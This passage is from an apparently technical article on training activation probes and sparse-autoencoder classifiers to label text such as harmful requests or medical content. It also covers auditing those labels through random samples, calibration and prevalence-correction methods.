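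They conclude that even a bad classifier can be an effective filter if the threshold is low enough and the model is large enough. However, they tested this only by varying the threshold of their best probe. A worse probe may rank some medical text so low that removing it would mean deleting most of the corpus.

Labels for larger units of text worked surprisingly well. Instead of using the SAE rules, Rathi and Radford had Claude label whole sentences or documents and gave every token the label of its sentence or document. Probes trained on these labels agreed with the SAE labels almost as well as probes trained on the SAE labels themselves. They were somewhat worse filters, and the gap grew with model size. For a concept that no SAE feature captures well, labelling sentences with a language model may be a reasonable alternative.

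Their last experiment tested whether a probe can be better than the labels it learns from. They trained a weak probe on a 13-million-parameter model and used it to label new training text. They then trained a second probe, on the 224-million-parameter models, using only those weak labels. The second probe was better than the weak one for tokens but consistently worse for documents.

One possible reason is that a document supplies only one document label but hundreds of token labels, so token errors have more chance to average out. Rathi and Radford did not test this explanation. They also treated the SAE labels for tokens as correct, so the experiment shows that a probe can correct a weaker probe's errors, but not that it can correct the errors of the SAE rules.

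### Random and systematic errors

Random errors in the training labels do less harm to a probe than systematic ones. Suppose half the examples are positive and each label is flipped with probability *r*. The group labelled positive then contains a share *r* of true negatives, and the group labelled negative contains a share *r* of true positives. The difference between their average activations is:

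[(1 − r)μ₊ + rμ₋] − [(1 − r)μ₋ + rμ₊] = (1 − 2r)(μ₊ − μ₋)

With 10% of labels flipped at random, the vector is 20% shorter but still points in the same direction, and more examples reduce the noise. Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out. If the labels miss all texts about wound care, those texts count as negatives and change the direction. Adding examples with the same mistake doesn't correct the direction, and a test set labelled by the same rules won't reveal the mistake.

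Random and systematic errors also leave different text in the corpus. If the filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each medical token, a 20-token passage has practically no chance of remaining intact. A systematic error can leave whole articles on one subject untouched, and a model could learn that subject fully. Random errors leave fragments of every subject, so they could still cause more damage on average across medicine, but someone removing dangerous knowledge may care more about the one subject that remains.

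Rathi and Radford say the noise in their SAE labels is systematic, so the random-flip experiment does not simulate the errors those labels are most likely to have. SAE features can easily cause systematic errors. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Medical features with the same limitation would leave French medical text in the corpus.

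Feature descriptions can also be wrong. In the same study, a feature described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. Sorting features by their descriptions could therefore discard useful features or keep irrelevant ones. Rathi and Radford's quality check should catch some of these cases, and requiring two active features gives further protection.

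### SAE features and ordinary probes as classifiers

Most comparisons have not found that SAEs help under distribution shift. The reason to expect a benefit is that a classifier using only a few SAE features should have fewer spurious cues to rely on, if those features correspond to real concepts.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers with scarce data, unbalanced classes, randomly flipped labels and shifted texts. On the eight shifted test sets, which included translations and altered names, the SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression on the activations. In three cases, the researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance and dropped the less relevant ones. This sometimes helped slightly, but most of the drop in performance remained, so the main cause was that the relevant features themselves did not carry over, rather than that the classifiers relied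 on spurious ones.

How often SAE classifiers beat ordinary probes also depends on the baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled SAE features over all tokens, the SAE classifier outperformed probes that read only the last token on 19.6% of 60 datasets. The share fell to 8.7% after they let the ordinary probes use attention pooling as well.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a clearer result from classifiers they trained to detect harmful requests and tested on new datasets and new jailbreaks. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect even on the new data. A single SAE feature could not separate the training examples. About 20 features separated them well but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations were also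 worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

The linear probes succeeded even though they were trained on HarmBench and Alpaca, two datasets much like those used to train Wang and colleagues' harm probes, which failed. But Smith and colleagues had removed formatting differences between the two datasets. They had also added harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks and requests that looked harmful but only asked for something innocent, such as a word count. Such examples make surface cues less useful during training and may explain much of the improvement.

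For other concepts, neither method is dependable. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested how well both methods detect whether a question can be answered from the information given. On the dataset used for training, linear probes were about 90% accurate and the best single SAE features about 80%. On other datasets, both varied widely in accuracy. Some features worked well on the new data, but the usual selection method, which uses only the training dataset, failed to find them.

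Some failures may come from new combinations of familiar concepts. In simulations with more concepts than dimensions, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that both linear probes and sparse autoencoders could fail when an example contained two concepts that had never occurred together in training.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes classifiers that find names, addresses and other personal details in English and Japanese messages. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained them on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. The classifier using SAE features found more of the personal details than those using raw activations, and its performance dropped less between synthetic and real data. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result.

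The test also differs from the others in ways that could explain the result. It labelled individual tokens, used a smaller SAE and included a language that the probed model did not officially support. Its main classifiers were collections of decision trees, which split the data on one number at a time. Such splits are better suited to SAE features, where each number is meant to have its own meaning, than to raw activations, where a concept is usually represented by a combination of many numbers. Goodfire also tested attention probes, which came closer to the SAE classifier but still did worse on real messages.

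SAE features can help find problems in the source set. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that closing brackets helped distinguish their harmful prompts from their harmless ones. Kantamneni and colleagues found a punctuation feature that separated AI-written from human texts with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could have found the same cue by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest.

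## How can a human-checked sample show whether the labels and scores are right?

People can check a probe's labels by reading a sample of the chats and comparing the labels with their own judgments. The value of this check depends on which chats they read, how many they read and how reliably they judge them.

### Why the sample has to be random

An audit sample has to come from the target corpus, because error rates measured on the source set may not hold there. Auditors also have to select texts at random, with a known, nonzero chance of selection for every text in the corpus, though the chances can differ between texts. Each sampled text then represents a known number of unread ones. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes the same sampling requirement for a method that uses human labels to correct a language model's annotations.

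Reading only the top hits breaks this rule and can give a very misleading result. In the earlier corpus of 1,000,000 chats with 2,000 positives, the probe flags 1,800 positives and 9,980 negatives. Suppose the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread.

| Chats read | Share that are truly positive |
|---|---|
| Top 100 | Nearly 100% |
| Top 1,000 | 90% |
| All 11,780 flagged chats | 15% |
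| Chats just above the threshold | About 1% |

Someone who read the top 100 would find almost no mistakes, although 85% of the flags are wrong. The top hits are still worth reading to find out what the probe responds to, but they can't be used to estimate precision.

Anyone who uses audited texts to move the threshold or retrain the probe also needs a fresh sample to measure the result.

### Precision is easier to measure than recall

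Suppose people read 400 of the 11,780 flagged chats, chosen at random, and find 61 positives. The estimated precision p is 15%, and the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.153 × 0.847 / 400) = 0.035

Precision is therefore between about 12% and 19%, which is accurate enough for most decisions.

Recall also depends on the positives that the probe missed. There are 200 of these among 988,220 unflagged chats, or about one in 4,900. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged chats has an 82% chance of containing none.

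Finding none does not show that there are none. If a share p of the unflagged chats is positive, the chance that n random ones are all negative is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is known as the rule of three.

With a sample of 1,000, up to 0.3% of the unflagged chats (about 2,965) could be positive. Recall could then be as low as 1,800 / (1,800 + 2,965) = 38%, although the true recall is 90%. The number of true flags is also an estimate, which widens the range further. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares several ways to calculate an interval for recall from samples like these.

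To show that recall is at least 80%, the auditors would have to rule out more than 450 misses, which means reading about 6,600 unflagged chats and finding no positives. But if the corpus contained 200 misses, a sample of that size would include at least one of them 74% of the time, so the auditors would probably have to read even more.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have faced this problem for years. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and hand over the relevant ones. To check the search, reviewers read a random sample of the documents it did not return. They use the sample to estimate elusion, the share of all the unreturned documents that are relevant.

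A sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion, the share of unflagged documents that are relevant, to within two percentage points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on that sample size. Two points is a wide margin when relevant documents are rare. A probe that flagged nothing in the million chats would miss every positive, yet its elusion would be only 0.2%. Grossman and Cormack (2021) warn in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that the margin of error for recall from such samples is several times larger than the stated one. A sample of 2,400 random chats would contain only about five positives from which to estimate recall.

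The results can be hard to interpret, as a 2023 patent case shows. Deal Genius searched its emails, then read 2,397 of the roughly 590,000 documents left over and found two relevant ones, an elusion of 0.08%. Philip Favro, the special master appointed by the court to settle the dispute, applied this rate to a later count of 662,502 documents and estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained. These figures come from his *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95% interval for that estimate is wide, from about 70 to 2,000.

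The other side then proposed a new search term, which found 28 more documents, all relevant. None of them had been in the sample, but a properly drawn sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time. Their absence was therefore little reason to doubt the elusion test, although Favro took it as one. The new search was better for finding a particular kind of missed document, but only the random sample could be used to estimate how many remained.

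Elusion tests work better when the concept is more common. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example in which a search has found about 4,000 relevant documents. Reviewers find three more in a sample of 1,078 documents the search rejected, so recall is estimated at between 83% and 99%.

An audit should also cover the whole procedure, including any keyword search or language model used alongside the probe. In Grossman and Cormack's example, three successive steps have recalls of 70%, 80% and 75%, so together they find only 42% of the relevant documents. Testing only the last step would miss most of that loss.

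### Reading more near the threshold

Auditors can read more of the chats that are likely to be informative, provided they correct for it afterwards. If πᵢ is the chance that chat i entered the sample, and yᵢ is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, then:

estimated number of positives = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

One way to choose which texts to check is to divide the corpus into score bands, called strata, and sample each at its own rate. Another is to give each text its own probability of selection. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) describes earlier work on both, including a method that concentrates on the texts the classifier is least certain about.

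*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested stratified sampling on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in notes of meetings with firms. Compared with simple random sampling, reading 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands and weighting the results reduced the spread of repeated recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. The spread of precision estimates fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

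If scores in the million chats are normally distributed as before, about 116 of the 200 misses are among the 20,000 unflagged chats closest to the threshold. If the auditors read 600 of these 20,000 and 400 of the other 968,220, they would expect to find three or four misses in the first group, each representing 33 chats. If they instead drew the 600 from all the unflagged chats, they would probably find none.

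But the sample now covers very little of the second group. If the auditors find no positives there, up to 3/400 of the group could be positive by the rule of three, or about 7,260 chats. That is a weaker guarantee than the limit of 2,965 from the simple random sample. If they find one positive, it represents 2,421 chats and lowers the estimated recall to about 40%.

Reading near the threshold therefore helps only if most of the misses are there. A probe that relies on a spurious cue can give very low scores to positives without the cue, as in the two-feature model. Mean pooling can also give a very low score to a harmful request in a long document. To catch such errors, the strata need to be based on something other than the probe's score, such as a keyword search or a second probe trained on very different contrast pairs. It is useful to read more of the chats that this second method flags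 and the original probe does not.

### Checking and repairing the probabilities

A reliability curve shows whether a probe's predicted probabilities match how often people judge the texts positive. The auditors group the sampled texts by predicted probability, for example 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each group, they plot the share of texts that people judged positive against the average prediction. If the texts had unequal chances of selection, the auditors must apply the weights described above to both figures. Points below the diagonal mean the probabilities are too high.

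Even a rough curve takes many human labels. With 50 texts in each of ten groups, or 500 in total, a group's share near one half still has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Platt scaling is a simple way to correct the probabilities. It passes the score f through a logistic curve with two fitted numbers, A and B:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B))

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never get a lower probability. Suppose five texts, in order of increasing score, have the labels no, yes, no, yes and yes. The method starts with 0 for each no and 1 for each yes, giving 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second value is higher than the third, so it replaces both with their average, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The method can fit a curve of almost any rising shape, but here it assigned a probability of exactly 0 based on one text.

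*Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on eight problems with 32 to 8,192 labels. Platt scaling was better below roughly 200 to 1,000 labels, and isotonic regression was at least as good above that. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found isotonic regression unstable on small samples. For a rare concept, the number of positives matters more than the total number of labels. A thousand random chats from the million would contain about two positives, while the 400 audited flagged chats contain about 61.

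Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that logistic regression was usually well calibrated without correction, but they tested it on data like its training data. A good reliability curve on the source set is therefore weak evidence of calibration on the corpus. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on new data using only source labels and unlabelled new texts. Two corpora can look identical and have identical scores, yet differ in which texts are positive.

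They also tested language models that state a probability that an answer is correct. Platt scaling fitted on one task had a 34% harm rate on another. A simpler correction with one fitted number had a 9% harm rate when fitted on only 16 labels from the new task. Sixteen random labels would not be enough for a concept as rare as the one in the million chats.

A few labels can be enough to correct a detector when only its threshold is wrong. In *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025), about 14 labelled records of AI agents at work raised a detector's F1 from 0.67 to 0.86.

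### A probe for medical errors on other corpora

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) measured ranking and calibration under several kinds of shift. Their probes predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They took 500 exam questions from the MedQA dataset, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles. They trained logistic probes on the textbook style for four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

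| What changed | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Corpus: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Corpus: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The probes' average AUROC on held-out textbook questions was only 0.775, so the largest loss left them close to guessing. Probes trained on MedMCQA itself reached 0.766 on that dataset, so the activations still contained the information. Rewriting MedMCQA questions in MedQA's format did not help. The researchers suspect the cause is how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers, but they reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations.

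The raw scores were severely miscalibrated, with predicted probabilities differing from observed frequencies by 0.34 on average. Platt scaling reduced this gap to 0.14. Isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.23, probably because the calibration sample was too small for that method. Even after Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations of model and style had a gap below 0.05, a common standard for good calibration.

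For Llama-3-8B, the best threshold was 0.64 for textbook questions, 0.97 for patients' questions, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial ones. Despite these differences, using a fixed threshold of 0.5 lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points. The researchers chose each threshold on the same 200 statements they used to score it, so some of the variation between thresholds is noise.

### Errors that cancel out between subgroups

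A probe can be well calibrated overall but badly miscalibrated for every kind of text in the corpus. Suppose it gives 1,000 chats a probability of 0.3, and 300 of them are positive. The reliability curve shows a perfect match at 0.3. But if half the chats are short and 10% of those are positive, then 50% of the long ones must be. The probability is 20 points too high for the short chats and 20 points too low for the long ones.

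Precision can hide similar differences. Suppose the assistant refused in 1,780 of the 11,780 flagged chats, and people audit 200 chats from each group.

| Flagged chats | Total | Audited | Found positive | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply is a refusal | 1,780 | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Any other reply | 10,000 | 200 | 14 | 7% |

The overall precision is (1,780 × 0.60 + 10,000 × 0.07) / 11,780 = 15%, the same as before. Pooling the 400 audited chats without weighting them would give 34%, because refusals make up half of the sample but only 15% of the flagged chats. An auditor would not learn from the overall figure that the probe's flags are useful when the assistant refused and nearly worthless otherwise.

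The results in earlier sections suggest dividing the audit by length, format, language, source and whether the reply is a refusal. With a precision near 15%, 100 audited chats in a group give a margin of error of about 7 points. Five properties with three values each would make 243 combinations, too many to audit separately. It is more realistic to audit at least 100 chats for each value of each property, and to check any apparent problem with a second sample, because one group in a comparison of 20 will probably look unusual by chance.

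Comparing how often the probe flags texts from different sources requires no labels and can show which sources to read first. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a probe's threshold so that 10% of tokens in a general text collection would exceed it. In number-heavy answers, 3.8% of tokens exceeded the same threshold, compared with 12.7% in chat instructions. Such a difference does not prove that the labels are wrong, because the concept may be more common in one source than another.

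If the subgroups need different corrections, one can fit a separate Platt curve to each. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes this for clusters of similar examples, because a single curve works only if the calibration error is the same everywhere. Each curve needs its own labels, so this is practical only for a few large groups.

### When the auditors are wrong

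The arithmetic so far assumes that auditors judge every chat correctly. With a rare concept, even a small error rate can badly distort the estimate of recall. Suppose auditors wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless chats as harmful. In a sample of 1,000 unflagged chats, they would report about five misses, which implies nearly 5,000 in the corpus instead of 200. Estimated recall would fall from 90% to about 26%.

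A second person should therefore check every positive found among the unflagged chats. They should also check a random share of the chats marked negative, because checking only the positives would never recover those the first reader overlooked, which would bias the result the other way.

Labellers tend to disagree less if they have a written definition before the audit, with borderline examples such as "Help me pick locks" and the reason for each decision. It also helps if they all label the same few dozen texts as practice. If the definition changes afterwards, someone has to relabel the earlier texts.

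Auditors should not see the probe's score or label. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) reports that showing people a language model's labels can make them less accurate when the model is wrong, because they may accept its suggestion uncritically. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who can guess the expected answer to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the questioner's unintended cues. Mixing flagged and unflagged chats in random order keeps auditors from inferring the label from a chat's position.

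Disagreement between experts also limits how good a probe can appear. Grossman and Cormack estimate that if one expert labelled a whole collection and a second expert's labels served as the standard, the first would have a recall and precision of only about 65%. If a majority vote of three experts replaced the first expert's labels, both figures would rise to about 75%. These numbers come from legal review and will differ for other concepts, but a measured precision of 65% could mean that a probe is about as good as a person. Having two people independently label part of every audit would provide a human figure for comparison. Their agreement can be measured with the proportion of positive agreement, described earlier for pairs of probes.

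### Language models as auditors

A language model can read far more chats than people can, but whether it can replace them depends on the task. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test that compares a model with a typical human annotator. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label and measures how much agreement changes. The model passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%, with an error rate of 5%.

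Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed the test in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35%). With the best of five prompting methods for each model, they passed in 95 (47%). About 100 items were often enough for the test.

For a rare concept, the human-checked sample should include many chats that the probe flagged or nearly flagged, because 100 chats drawn at random from the million would most likely all be negative. A pass shows only that the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, so it cannot reveal mistakes that the people and the model share.

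Using several language models as auditors does not prevent shared mistakes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) notes that different models often make highly correlated errors, and uses a limited number of human labels to correct for them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adds that models tend to agree with each other more than people do, which can hide real disagreement about a contested concept such as hate speech. The risk of shared mistakes is greatest when the auditing model also wrote or labelled the source set, as GPT-4o did in McKenzie and colleagues' study of high-stakes conversations.

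Models are more useful for finding candidates that people then check. Suppose a model reads 100,000 random unflagged chats, about 20 of which are misses. If it catches 90% of the misses and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other chats, people need to read only about 118 chats to confirm 18 misses. Scaling up to all 988,220 unflagged chats gives an estimate of 178 misses and a recall of 91% (range about 86% to 95%). Unlike the language model in a cascade, this model also reads chats with very low probe scores.

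The range leaves out the misses that the model failed to detect. If the model detected only half of all the misses, the estimated recall would be about 95%, which is too high. People can test the model on positives they have already confirmed, but most of those come from the flagged chats and may be easier to detect. They can also read a random sample of the chats that the model labelled negative. If they read 1,000 and find no positives, up to 0.3% of those chats could still be positive, by the rule of three.

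## Can counts and groups be corrected when some labels are wrong?

An audit can correct a total without correcting any single label. In the running example, the audit of 400 flagged chats implies about 1,800 positives among all the flags, but it doesn't show which of the unread chats are positive. The estimate is enough for a researcher who wants to know how common harmful requests are, but not for someone deleting harmful chats from a training set.

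### Working backwards from the flagged share

A probe flags a chat either because the chat is positive and the probe caught it, or because the chat is negative and the probe made a mistake:

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Solving this for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen introduced it for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. In its usual form, it is:

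prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of negatives that the probe leaves unflagged, or 1 minus the false positive rate. In the corpus of a million chats, the probe flags 1.178%, with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. The formula gives 0.00178 / 0.89 = 0.2%, which is the true share of chats that contain the concept. But an error of half a percentage point in the assumed specificity changes this estimate a lot. Assuming 0.995 gives 0.76%, and assuming 0.985 gives a negative share.

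| Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.985 | −0.36% | −3,600 |
| 0.990 (true) | 0.20% | 2,000 |
| 0.995 | 0.76% | 7,600 |

A mistake about recall does much less damage. Assuming 0.80 instead of 0.90 would raise the estimate only to 0.23%.

The estimator is far less sensitive to small changes in specificity when the concept is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it to estimate what share of skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents, have security vulnerabilities. The classifier flagged 26.1%, and the correction raised this to 26.5%. Adding half a percentage point to the specificity would have changed the result only to 26.9%.

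Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the estimator remains valid when prevalence differs between the human-labelled data and the corpus, provided recall and specificity are the same in both. With a probe, one could then measure the error rates on balanced contrast pairs and apply them to a corpus where the concept is rare, but specificity rarely carries over well enough for this. In the compliance study described earlier, moving a threshold to a new domain typically raised the false positive rate by two percentage points, which is ten times the prevalence in the million chats. Correcting a count with error rates from the source set can therefore make it seriously misleading.

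The error rates must also refer to the same unit as the flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies automatic checks on AI agents that carry out transactions, measured recall for patterns of failure, but its correction required recall for single conversational turns, so it presents the result as an order-of-magnitude illustration. Using a probe's error rates on tokens to correct a count of documents would create the same mismatch. In one batch, the checker flagged nothing, and no correction can recover a prevalence from zero flags.

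A negative estimate is at least a sign that something is wrong. Replacing it with zero, a common practice, hides this sign and can also bias the estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when it used the estimator on 65,704 pairs of review comments. In simulations for *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), cutting off at zero made the estimates too high on average when prevalence was at most 5% and specificity at most 95%. With a prevalence of 1% and a specificity of 99%, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 90% of the time.

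Measuring specificity on the corpus itself avoids shift but requires a very large audit. With 1,000 audited negatives, the estimate has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth over repeated samples) of 0.35 percentage points, which is larger than the prevalence. A 95% margin of error of 0.1 points would require about 48,000 negatives, but counting the positives among 7,700 random chats would give the same margin.

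Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected estimate from an automatic judge is better than such a plain count with the same number of human labels. If the judge's recall and specificity are both 95%, the corrected estimate is better only when prevalence is between about 6% and 94%. If both are below 85%, it is never better. They tested seven language models as judges of chatbot answers that people had voted on, and none was accurate enough for its corrected estimate to be better than the plain count.

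*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) avoids the worst of this problem. It counts documented pregnancies in police reports of car crashes, where the prevalence is about one in a thousand. It applies the estimator only to reports selected by an initial screening step, 78% of which were true cases. This makes the correction stable, but the count excludes cases the screening missed.

### Adding the audited error to the probe's count

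Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the audit sample to measure the probe's net error directly:

prevalence = mean probe label in the corpus + mean (human label − probe label) in the audit sample

Labels are 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a missed positive contributes +1 to the second term and a false flag contributes −1. If the auditors draw the sample at random from the corpus, the estimate is right on average no matter how inaccurate the probe is.

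PPI needs a sample with the same mix of texts as the corpus. Suppose someone used a balanced source set instead, and the probe had the same recall and false positive rate on it as on the corpus. The mean difference would be 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.01 = +4.5 points, and the estimated prevalence would be 5.7% instead of 0.2%.

Even with a proper random sample, PPI can give a worse estimate than ignoring the probe. In a sample of 1,000 chats, auditors would expect about two positives and ten false flags. If they find ten false flags and no misses, the estimate is 11,780 − 10,000 = 1,780 positives. With seven false flags, the estimate would be 4,780, and with thirteen it would be −1,220.

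*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the variance of the estimate as:

σ²_f / N + σ²_ε / n

Here σ²_f is the variance of the probe labels over N texts, and σ²_ε is the variance of the human-minus-probe differences over n audits. With a million probe labels, the first term is negligible. The differences have a variance of 0.0101, so 1,000 audits give a standard error of √(0.0101 / 1,000), or 0.32 percentage points. The human labels alone have a variance of 0.0020, which gives a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. The probe makes the estimate noisier because its false flags outnumber the true cases five to one.

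### Giving the probe less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by adding a weight λ:

prevalence = mean human label in the sample + λ × (mean probe label in the corpus − mean probe label in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best value is the covariance between human and probe labels divided by the variance of the probe labels, with a small adjustment for sample size. For yes-or-no labels, this is roughly the share of positives among flagged chats minus the share among unflagged ones. In the example it is 0.15, so PPI++ counts each flag as 0.15 of a positive.

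With this weight, the standard error falls to 0.13 points, slightly lower than with human labels alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the tuned estimate is never worse than either alternative in large samples, but a thousand chats are not a large sample for a concept this rare. They have a 14% chance of containing no positives, in which case the estimates of λ and prevalence are both zero.

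Stratified sampling helps much more. For example, auditors could read 250 flagged and 750 unflagged chats, then weight each group's result by its share of the corpus.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, 1,000 audited negatives | 0.35 |
| PPI, 1,000 random chats | 0.32 |
| Human labels only, 1,000 random chats | 0.14 |
| PPI++, 1,000 random chats | 0.13 |
| Human labels only, 250 flagged and 750 unflagged chats | 0.06 |

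The number of false flags is no longer a problem, because the auditors know exactly how many chats the probe flagged and need only estimate what share of them are positive. However, the figure of 0.06 overstates the certainty of the result. There is an 86% chance that the 750 unflagged chats the auditors read contain no misses. If they contain none, then by the rule of three there could still be nearly 4,000 positives among the unflagged chats they did not read.

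*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies PPI++ separately in each stratum, with its own λ, and adds up the weighted results. The paper proves that for averages, the variance in large samples is at most that of ordinary PPI++. The gain is largest when the automatic labels are much better in some strata than in others.

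### False differences between groups

Researchers often use labels to compare groups, for example to see whether one chat service receives more harmful requests than another. If the probe has the same error rates in both groups, the formula for the flagged share implies:

difference in flagged shares = (recall + specificity − 1) × true difference

The factor is 0.89 for the probe in the example, so the difference between the groups shrinks by only 11%. Ratios can shrink far more. If 0.1% of chats in one group and 0.3% in the other are positive, the probe flags 1.09% and 1.27%, so a concept that is three times as common in the second group appears only 16% more common.

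Unequal error rates can make two sources with the same share of positive chats appear to differ. Suppose sources A and B have 500,000 chats each, and 0.2% of the chats in both are positive. The probe's false positive rate is 1% in source A but 3% in source B, because many harmless chats in B have a format or vocabulary that leads the probe to label them positive.

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
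| Positive chats | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True flags | 900 | 900 |
| False flags | 4,990 | 14,970 |
| Flagged share | 1.2% | 3.2% |

Source B looks 2.7 times as harmful. Labelling more chats would not help, because the gap comes from labelling errors rather than chance. With a million labels, an ordinary confidence interval around the false difference would be very narrow.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which the correction made things worse. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions, and other language models judged whether the answers were correct. The judges were much less reliable on Gemma's answers. For the judge Mistral Large, recall plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

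| | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting both groups with the same error rates roughly doubled or tripled a difference that already had the wrong sign. Using separate human labels for each group corrected the sign, but the estimates were still too high. Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's error rates between groups before using one set for both, but this check is not enough. On mathematics questions, the error rates did not clearly differ, yet the shared correction turned a true difference of +0.3 points into −8.9 or −5.7.

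### Design-based supervised learning

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) offers a general correction for comparisons and regressions. According to the paper, raw labels are safe only if misses and false flags cancel out within every group. This is unlikely for a rare concept. In one of the paper's simulations, labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true regression coefficient only 40% of the time.

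Their method, design-based supervised learning, replaces each label with a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here Y is the human label, and g is a prediction of Y from the automatic label and other known properties of the text. R is 1 if a person read the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the known probability that the text entered the audit. Since R equals 1 with probability π, R / π averages 1 over repeated audits. The corrected value therefore averages g + (Y − g) = Y, even if g is badly wrong.

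The individual corrected values make no sense as labels, and only averages and regression coefficients based on many of them are meaningful. For example, if g is 0.15 and the text had a 2% chance of selection, the corrected value is 42.65 if a reader says yes, −7.35 if the reader says no, and 0.15 if nobody reads it.

For the two sources above, this principle means auditing each one separately. If people read 300 flagged chats from each, they should find about 46 positives in source A and 17 in source B. Scaling up to all flagged chats gives about 900 true flags in each source, so the false difference disappears. The 95% margin for the difference is about 480 chats, which is small compared with the gap of nearly 10,000 flags but too wide to detect a modest real difference. To find out whether the probe misses more positives in one source, people would also need to read unflagged chats from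 both.

Egami and colleagues tested the method by estimating how common various categories were in existing datasets, using 100 human labels for each. For misinformation, a language model's labels were 78% accurate. Using these labels directly gave a prevalence that was off by 9 percentage points, and the confidence intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time. After correction, the intervals contained it 96% of the time. The corrected estimate was typically off by 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 when using the human labels alone. For toxicity, the automatic labels were only 57% accurate, and adding them with the correction barely reduced the typical error, from 5.0 points to 4.9.

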